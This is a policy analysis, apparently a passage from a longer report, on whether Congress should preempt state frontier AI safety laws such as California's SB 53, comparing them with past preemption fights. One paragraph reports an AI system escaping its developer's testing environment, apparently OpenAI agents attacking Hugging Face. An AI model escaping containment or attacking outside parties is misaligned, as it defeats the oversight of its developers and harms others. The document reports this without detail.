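Nutrition labeling shows how federal preemption can gain support from its critics. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was needed, and state leaders feared weak rules and distant enforcement. The administration changed its position once the bill contained strict requirements and let states enforce them. The 2026 privacy bill, by contrast, offered Californians less protection than they already had.

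Companies also take a risk when they ask for a federal regulator. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame the agencies that regulate nuclear power and medicines for slowing innovation more than safety requires. A federal agency can keep a product off the market nationwide, while a company that dislikes one state's rule can usually still sell in other states.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

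The fourteen cases in the table are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not independent. Five concern smoking or tobacco, three concern greenhouse gases or smog, and the same companies, advocates and legislators appear in several cases. Tobacco companies that lost in one decade changed their methods in the next, so the later cases partly reflect what people had learned from the earlier ones.

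The cases are also famous because they were disputed. Companies obey many state rules that Congress never considers, and histories omit these rules because they caused no dispute. State legislatures also reject bills that might have provoked a federal law. Leaving out both groups makes a state law look more likely to cause a national fight than it is. The Supreme Court alone decided roughly 130 preemption cases in the two decades that the Cato Institute's figure covers, and most of them never became part of the debate over state regulation.

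The table probably underrepresents federal floors more than any other outcome. Only one row is simply a floor, but Congress has used floors widely, as in the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed. A floor takes little away from states, so it causes less conflict, and a collection of well-known fights will therefore contain more ceilings than a random sample of federal laws. State officials surveyed by ACIR, a former federal advisory commission on relations between levels of government, thought there was too much preemption but rated partial preemption, which usually sets a floor, among the better forms.

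The scholars also developed their theories from some of the same cases. Elliott and his colleagues based theirs on the car laws, so those laws cannot independently test it. Predicting later events is a better test, and the theories have done less well on it. DeShazo and Freeman expected a federal climate law soon, and Carlson thought the state climate programs were likely to spread as earlier pollution programs had. More states did adopt California's car limits, but Congress never passed the expected climate law.

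Outside events may explain some of these outcomes. The Surgeon General's 1964 report prompted both New York's cigarette law and the federal one within eighteen months, so the federal law was not simply a response to New York's. ChoicePoint's sale of records to thieves did more to spread data breach laws than California's statute did in its first year and a half, though without the statute the company might not have disclosed the sale. News reports on Cambridge Analytica weakened opposition to California's privacy measure and brought the issue of privacy before Congress.

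Elections can change the outcome even when the state law and the industry's costs stay the same. EPA refused California's greenhouse-gas waiver in 2008 and granted it in 2009 on the same application. If the 2024 election had gone the other way, the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II would probably still be in force, and California's regulation of carbon dioxide from cars would look more like a success.

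Researchers can partly solve this problem for state and city laws by comparing many places over many years, as Shipan and Volden did with smoking. They cannot do this for federal law, because there is only one Congress and each fight happens once. The cases are more useful for showing how a state law can affect Congress than for estimating how often it does.

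## State frontier AI laws and the federal response, 2024 to 2026

California passed the first state safety law for frontier AI in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Federal officials and members of Congress have since tried to override state AI laws with a moratorium, an executive order, an agency statement and two versions of a bill. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the moratorium or either version of the bill, and one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it to allow stricter state laws.

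### A vetoed bill in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The computing threshold came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states kept using the threshold.

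SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The most disputed provision would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

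Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used for a sensitive task could be more dangerous. He also asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized public disclosure, incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns.

### Three laws with much the same text

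Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law relies mainly on disclosure and drops the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing risky models. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a report on each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test their models for catastrophic risk and decide whether to release them. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These larger companies also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

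Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

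If Congress or a federal agency sets rules for incident reports, SB 53 allows California officials to let companies follow those rules instead of the state's, provided the officials decide that the federal rules are at least about as strict. This clause covers only incident reports.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office in its Department of Financial Services, where large developers must register. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3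 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. It is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Illinois thus revived an audit requirement from SB 1047 that California had dropped.

Because the later laws are based largely on SB 53, a company can write one safety framework and adapt it for each state. The laws differ mostly in deadlines, audits and penalties, and a company can usually follow the strictest rule, as many companies do with data breach laws.

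### Federal action without a federal standard

The first federal attempt to stop state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025. The House passed it in May, and its Senate sponsors made it a condition of federal broadband funding. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

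The closest precedent for the moratorium is the Energy Department's "no-standard standard" for appliances in the 1980s, which would have blocked state efficiency rules while requiring nothing of manufacturers. However, the department acted under a law Congress had already passed, and a court stopped it, whereas the moratorium never became law.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed that December, used lawsuits and funding conditions instead. It ordered the Justice Department to form its task force on state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband money they had left after paying to build networks. In 1992 Congress had threatened to withhold health grants from states that let shops sell tobacco to minors. The president attached the broadband condition himself, so a state could argue that Congress never agreed to it.

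The order resembles the earlier one against state climate laws. The Justice Department later won its case against New York's climate superfund law, but there it could rely on the Clean Air Act, and no comparable federal statute regulates frontier AI.

The Federal Trade Commission made a broader legal claim. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement would treat laws such as Colorado's AI Act as preempted by implication wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) repeated the objection that the commission lacks this authority.

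In 2019 the Transportation Department similarly claimed that the 1975 fuel-economy act preempted California's carbon dioxide limits for cars. The department had a stronger case because that act has an express preemption clause, while the commission has to infer preemption from a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The commission also proposed only a policy statement, which does not bind courts.

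The White House also lobbied a state legislature directly. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. It would also have required large developers to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026, calling the measure "an unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

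In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under its framework, Congress would preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and would not create a new agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The closest precedent is the cigarette labeling act of 1965, which imposed one light national requirement on companies and protected them from stricter state ones.

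### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was an anti-discrimination law rather than a frontier safety law. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged the act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

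The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado was already reconsidering the act. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it, and in 2025, months before Trump's order, the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026. No court ruled on the administration's legal theories, but the episode shows that a lawsuit can add to the pressure on a state whose leaders are already unsure about a law.

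### What the companies asked for

AI companies began asking for federal preemption before any state had a frontier law in force. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or followed a similar European code. Anthropic also preferred a national standard but endorsed SB 53 in September, arguing that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted.

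The wider technology industry emphasizes the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the group's assumptions about adoption. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it reveals little about the cost of three similar laws for the largest developers.

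At a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, the association's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted consistent rules across all 50 states and warned that conflicting ones would hurt small businesses most. That concern applies more to general AI rules than to the frontier laws, which place their heaviest duties on large companies.

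Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, they disagree more about what states may add to a federal law than about what that law should require.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks like those the state laws require, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

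In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized". The draft did not distinguish that term from preemption. It would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content.

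This most resembles the 2009 climate bill, which would have suspended state carbon caps for six years while a federal cap replaced them. In both cases, the time limit would have let states regulate again if they were dissatisfied with the federal program, unless Congress extended the limit.

The time limit did not satisfy critics. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but judged it harmful on balance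 because of its sweeping preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act's duties

The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills for different House committees. After seven weeks of comments, they introduced its safety provisions on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill borrows heavily from state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of what a safety framework must contain closely follow California's. It adopts New York's deadline for incident reports, requires large developers to register, and, like Illinois, requires outside audits.

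| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The same | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Content of the framework | The company sets its own risk thresholds | The same | It must also meet federal minimum requirements |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year, with further reviews of the largest developers |
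| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Power to suspend a model | None | None | Commerce Department, in an emergency |

The federal duties are stronger on most points. The state laws mainly require a company to describe its safety practices and follow them, so a company with a weak plan can comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether the plan was good enough and to report at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law has such a test, and even SB 1047 left the judgment mainly to developers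 and, after a lawsuit, to courts.

If the outside organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend work on a model or use of it, including use inside the company. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison.

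The federal bill's penalties would also accrue daily, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. Under California's law, it would owe at most $1 million if a court counted the delay as a single violation.

State laws are stronger in other ways. They cover companies by revenue alone, while the federal bill requires both revenue and spending. A company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years needs a framework under California's law but would not under the federal bill. If it instead earned $60 million a year and had spent $1.2 billion, it would need one under the federal bill but not under California's law. California also protects whistleblowers, as the June draft did, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

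The federal duties could also weaken over time. A Commerce Department official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them. The appliance law of 1987, by contrast, forbids the Energy Department to weaken a standard.

### What section 9(b) would take from the states

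Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

The savings clause would preserve laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and states' rules for their own use of AI. The section is narrower than the June draft. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive, for example, because it does not concern catastrophic risk. But the new version has no time limit.

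The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal act, SB 53 would lose its main duties. If it means obligations that states create after Congress acts, SB 53 would survive and only later laws would be blocked. The ban on enforcing state laws and the sponsors' summary both support the first reading, but a company or a state would probably have to go to court to settle the question.

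The clause may also reach beyond frontier AI. Federal duties would apply only to companies with models above 10^26 operations, but the preemption covers anyone who builds an AI model. The preempted area of incident reporting includes the "material failure of a safety mitigation" and is not limited to catastrophic harm. If a state required the maker of a small medical AI system to report failures that endangered patients, the maker could argue that section 9(b) blocked the requirement, even though the federal act would not require it to report anything. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers.

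The bill could also leave a gap in regulation, because it sets no delay for preemption but gives large developers a year before they need a federal framework or an audit. If Congress had enacted it on January 1, 2027, enforcement of California's framework rules could have ended that day, and the federal ones would have begun in January 2028. Deeper reviews of the largest developers would start up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first organization able to do them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Congress left a similar gap when it ended state labels for genetically modified food in 2016.

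Overall, the FRONTIER Act most resembles the nutrition labeling law of 1990, which combined strict federal requirements with state enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could sue for penalties. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or suspend a state's lawsuit, so the Justice Department could take over a case and settle it for less than the state wanted.

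### Trahan's November proposal

On November 19, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. It would turn the ceiling in section 9(b) into a floor, so that federal law would displace weaker state requirements but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and by the end of the month Trahan had not published the full text.

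The table shows how both versions would apply to particular state rules if "new" is read in the first way and the revised bill keeps the 72-hour deadline.

| State rule | Section 9(b) as introduced | Trahan's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15 days to report an incident | Displaced | Displaced, because it is weaker |
| New York's 72 hours | Displaced | Unclear, because it is equally strict |
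| A future state deadline of 48 hours | Barred | Allowed |
| A future state duty to get approval before release, based on an outside safety review | Barred | Allowed |
| California's protection for whistleblowers | Probably survives | Survives |

The proposal most resembles the federal minimum age for buying tobacco, which states may exceed. Safety laws are harder to compare than ages, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some ways and weaker in others. It might require faster incident reports from fewer companies, or more audits with smaller penalties. Congress faced the same difficulty with California's car standards and decided in 1977 to compare them with federal ones "in the aggregate". Trahan's bill would need a similar test and someone to apply it.

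A floor would give companies much less of what they want, because they would have one set of federal duties in all 50 states but would still have to follow any stricter state law. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, told the December panel that Congress should instead match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts case by case. Fiefia suggested leaving catastrophic risks to the federal government and matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. He also called three years "a lifetime in AI" and objected to preempting state laws for that long, as the June draft would have done.

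### After the midterm elections

The November elections strengthened supporters of state AI laws. Democrats, who made up most of the critics of the June draft, will control the House in January. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about data centers and electricity bills.

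The House bill is unlikely to become law before the current Congress ends. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass by early January, its sponsors must start again, and a new version will face a Senate filibuster and a possible veto, the same obstacles as a federal privacy law. Both are harder to overcome if the bill sets only a minimum standard that states can exceed, because many Republicans and companies supported a federal law mainly to stop state rules.

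The dispute over state frontier AI laws is at a stalemate for now. As of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and New York's law had yet to take effect. SB 53 will soon have outlasted a change of control in Congress, but that is not a severe test of its durability because the new majority is friendlier to state laws than the old one. More states may act in 2027, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

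## How far the earlier cases apply to frontier AI

In the earlier cases, a state rule was most likely to spread or to reach Congress when a few national companies sold a product that was costly to make in several versions. It helped if the state had a large market and other states were preparing different rules. Legislators had a reason to act when residents could see the harm, and Congress usually passed a law of any strength only when the industry could accept it. Frontier AI has some of these features, often only in part.

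### Six features compared

| Feature | Where it mattered | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to make in several versions | Cars, appliances | Yes for the model, no for the documents that state laws require |
| Large state market | California's car rules | Yes, and many developers also have their headquarters in California |
| A few national companies | Cars, cigarettes | Yes for frontier developers, no for the wider AI industry |
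| Differing state rules | Cars in the 1960s, appliances in the 1980s | Only slightly for frontier laws, clearly for AI laws as a whole |
| Visible local harm | Smog, fires from cigarettes | Little so far |
| An industry able to live with a federal rule | Appliances, tobacco in 2009 | Probably for large developers, less clearly if states may add to the rule |

The cost of separate versions depends on what a law requires. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that developers of large general-purpose models spend heavily on research and data centers before they have any customers, then serve each new customer at little cost. They can also build several products on one model. Suppose a company spends $400 million to train a model. Training a different one for California could cost nearly as much, while a safety report for the state might cost $1 million. The laws in force or about to take effect mostly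 require reports.

California's power over AI companies comes from their location as well as from its customers. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicts that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard, partly because so many AI companies have their headquarters there. California did not have this advantage with carmakers, which were based in Detroit. But California's members of Congress also represent the AI companies based in the state, which may make the delegation less united than it was in 1967. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-wrote the main federal bill to displace California's law.

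The earlier cases match frontier AI least well on local harm. Los Angeles had its own smog, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model could happen anywhere, and the state laws aim to prevent one that has not happened yet. Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison, and in 2008 EPA refused California's waiver partly because the harm was not specific to the state. AI incidents have so far strengthened the argument for federal action. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted one of its supporters, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, on an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. She was apparently referring to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

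It is also unclear which federal rules the industry would accept. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Computer & Communications Industry Association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, even before Trahan proposed letting states set stricter rules. Industry support would not guarantee that preemption passes. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

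### Rules on building a model and rules on using it

A developer trains a model once and offers the same model in every state, so if one state restricts the training data, the restriction in effect applies everywhere. Rules on how AI is used, by contrast, can vary by state. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell employees when they use it in employment decisions (Haykel 2025, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*). A company with offices in Chicago and Indianapolis can follow these rules in Chicago without following them in Indianapolis. Similarly, Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for set periods before their own elections.

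Most state AI laws concern how AI is used. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Many dealt with sexual images or political advertising, and only Colorado's placed significant requirements on the development of AI systems. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that Congress start by separating authority over development from authority over deployment.

Congress made a similar distinction when it took over most standards for making cars and tobacco products but let states regulate driving and sales. The federal AI proposals follow the same pattern. The June 2026 draft covered state laws on developing models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on deployment and use in place, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

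Companies and states would still argue over particular rules. Suppose a state barred hospitals from buying an AI system unless its developer had passed an outside safety audit. The state would call this a rule for hospitals. The developer could cite the 2004 case in which the Supreme Court treated Los Angeles rules on buying fleet vehicles as emission standards. The state could cite the tobacco cases in response, in which courts let states ban sales of products whose design they could not regulate. The outcome would depend largely on the wording of the savings clause.

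A rule on use can also change how a company builds its model. If one state barred chatbots from giving minors certain advice, a developer could add a filter for users there or retrain the model for everyone. If retraining were cheaper or more reliable, the rule would affect users in other states even if those states didn't adopt it.

Some rules for developers, however, can differ between states without adding much work. A company can report the same failure to New York and California on different deadlines. The argument for uniformity is therefore strongest for rules that would change a model or stop its release, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later dropped. A developer could block New Yorkers from using a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not keep a model out of the state after publishing it for anyone to download.

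### Similar state laws as a draft for Congress

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins called transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection natural subjects for a first federal law. Within a year, three states had passed frontier AI laws and the FRONTIER Act had borrowed from all three. Obernolte and Trahan wrote about their June draft in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They credited the states with "serious work", then argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

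The 1990 car emissions limits and the 2026 privacy bill also drew on state rules. If the states agree on definitions and thresholds, Congress has fewer disputes to settle and can see whether companies manage to comply.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft of the bill because the preemption clause would have stopped states from requiring even modest transparency. The group endorsed the July version after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to a release on Capitol Releases. This resembles the bargains over appliances and tobacco.

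Part of California's law already has nationwide effect, because people in every state can read the safety frameworks that companies publish to comply with it. Incident reports, however, go only to the governments that require them. As with other de facto national standards, companies could stop publishing the frameworks if California repealed its law.

Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws. That lack of evidence was a weak test of the frontier laws, since California's did not take effect until two weeks later. A better test will come in 2027, when the largest developers have to follow both California's and New York's laws.

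### Where the comparison breaks down

No statute gives any state a waiver for AI, so a federal ceiling would apply to California like any other state unless Congress included an exemption. If Congress copied the 1967 car law and exempted states whose frontier laws were in force by January 1, 2026, only California would qualify, and it would have to explain why it needed its own rules. It could point to its experience with the industry, but it could not claim that its residents face a special danger, as it did with smog.

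National security gives the federal government a stronger claim to authority over frontier AI than it had over cars or food labels, because the most serious risks include help with chemical and biological weapons. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that federal agencies already have much of the relevant expertise and can recruit technical staff more easily than states can. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, evaluates models for national security risks, but it can do so without Congress displacing state disclosure rules.

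Critics of state regulation also point to competition with China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that he and others feared the United States could be falling behind. This is an argument against burdensome rules at any level of government, since a demanding federal law could slow American developers more than three state disclosure laws do.

Frontier AI also changes faster than the subjects of the earlier laws. Congress took 6 years to follow California on smog and 13 on appliances. At that pace, a federal frontier AI law would follow California's 2025 law in 2031 or 2038. Alvarez (2025) notes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that ten years earlier there were no transformer models, the type behind today's chatbots. A rule based on the computing power used in training could become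 outdated while Congress was still debating it. State laws can become outdated too, but a state can amend its law more easily than Congress can, and a mistake in a state law affects fewer people.

The frontier laws also give the industry less reason to want a federal rule than the conflicting car rules of the 1960s did. State legislators have tried to avoid such conflicts. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill failed in 2026, and a Vermont Democrat lead a task force through which younger state lawmakers coordinate their AI policies, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even identical laws impose some extra cost if each state has its own registry and reporting office, but a large developer can absorb that cost more easily than a carmaker could design a third version of a car.

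Most of the conflict comes from other technology laws. Keith reports that at the December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. The industry might therefore accept federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for relief from state laws on other subjects. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed such a trade. Developers would have to meet somewhat stricter transparency rules than the states had set, and in return Congress would block state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years. In the earlier cases, by contrast, Congress mostly displaced state rules on the same subject as its own.

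### Which premises of 2025 still hold

Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, although some first federal steps made sense. They relied on several facts about state law that later changed.

| State law in September 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No state has a law aimed at frontier models | Three states do, with much the same text |
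| Colorado alone has broad duties for developers | Colorado replaced its law before it took effect |
| California's SB 1047 is dead | Its ban on risky releases has not returned, but Illinois has adopted outside audits |
| Most proposals for frontier developers focus on transparency | True of California and New York, while Illinois also requires audits |

There are now more frontier laws, but still little conflict among them. This leaves their argument against broad preemption mostly intact. Colorado's retreat strengthens that argument, because they had considered Colorado the state most likely to set an unwanted national standard. Their argument for federal rules on model development has also become stronger, because Congress now has state laws to build on.

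The advice to wait for conflict but act before state laws become entrenched may not work if states copy each other closely. Their laws could then become entrenched without much conflict, as data breach laws largely did.

### How much state law should Congress displace?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. But *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) argues that nobody can settle the right division of authority in advance. Electricity, for example, reached American homes in the 1880s, and cities were its main regulators until states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to regulate interstate wholesale sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over them, while states kept control of retail sales.

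Bullock therefore wants Congress to decide on its own rules first, displace only state laws on the same subjects, and soon revisit the division between federal and state authority. For example, a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers could replace the matching parts of California's SB 53 but should not affect state laws on self-driving cars. He suggests that even three years of preemption may be too long, since ChatGPT came out less than three years before he wrote. The FRONTIER Act follows his advice on scope fairly closely but sets no end date for preemption.

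This approach depends on Congress regularly revisiting the subject, which it often fails to do. The main rules of the 2003 spam law have never changed, and three privacy bills have failed since 2022. Bullock acknowledges that polarization makes a step-by-step approach harder than it was in the twentieth century. He also concedes that early regulation can lock a technology into a bad path, which gives supporters of early preemption a reasonable argument.

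The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants a federal floor. In its report, Alvarez cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The Act broadly works that way for factories and power plants, but for new cars, California's waiver leaves companies with only two standards. An AI floor could leave developers with many. In response to complaints about a patchwork of state laws, Alvarez notes that companies have often opposed federal bills that would have given them uniform rules, especially on privacy.

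Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects more to the terms of preemption than to preemption itself. In his paper for the group, Haykel accepts that uniform federal rules could spare smaller companies high compliance costs, but he opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have displaced state laws without replacing them. The group's response to the 2026 bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), objects to the gap before federal reviews could begin and to the lack of an end date.

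Auditors and developers may be more willing to invest in a federal system if preemption is permanent, so that state rules can't replace the system a few years later. Obernolte and Trahan have argued that a national framework must survive changes in Congress and the White House. But a permanent preemption clause need not take effect before the federal duties are ready.

Writers who favor broader preemption emphasize that state laws can have effects beyond the state. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told Reason that state experiments work only while their effects stay inside the state: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that companies might withhold a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's rules on models. Cato would let states regulate matters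 within their borders, such as their own agencies' use of AI, and would rely on existing fraud and discrimination laws to address many other harms.

The argument for federal preemption is strongest against state laws that restrict how developers train a model or whether they may release it. It is weaker against disclosure laws, because publishing a safety framework does not stop anyone in other states from using the model. National effects alone are also a poor reason for preemption, since California's pork rule has them too and the Supreme Court let it stand. Existing law mostly punishes harm after it happens, so it offers little protection against an accident that could kill dozens of people or cost more than the developer could pay.

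### Does delay protect state laws?

Supporters of preemption worry about delay. In May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" because state laws differ, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The history of data breach laws supports his conclusion, since state attorneys general defended their laws against a federal override. Frontier AI laws are beginning to gain similar defenders, such as the office New York created to register large developers.

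But delay does not guarantee a better federal offer. Between the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2026, the number of states with comprehensive laws grew from 5 to about 20, yet the later bill was much weaker. Federal AI proposals have moved in the opposite direction, from a moratorium with no federal rules in 2025 to Trahan's floor in November 2026. Party control explains both trends better than the number of state laws does, since Republicans wrote the 2026 privacy bill without Democrats, and Trahan proposed the floor after her party had won both chambers.

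Jung's claim also combines two effects. Differing state laws make an industry more eager for a federal rule, and they give more officials a reason to resist one. For frontier AI, the first effect is weak because the state laws are similar, but the second should grow as states hire staff and receive reports. Delay therefore probably helps entrench these laws, if states use them. If California collected incident reports and did nothing with them, its law would have few defenders, like the state spam laws that Congress displaced in 2003.

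Delay can also show that a state law is flawed. Bullock notes that Colorado's AI Act built considerable support for preemption before it took effect. He adds that a ban on state regulation carries a similar risk of backlash for the industry, because if serious harms occurred while states could not respond, voters might demand much heavier federal rules than the states would have passed.

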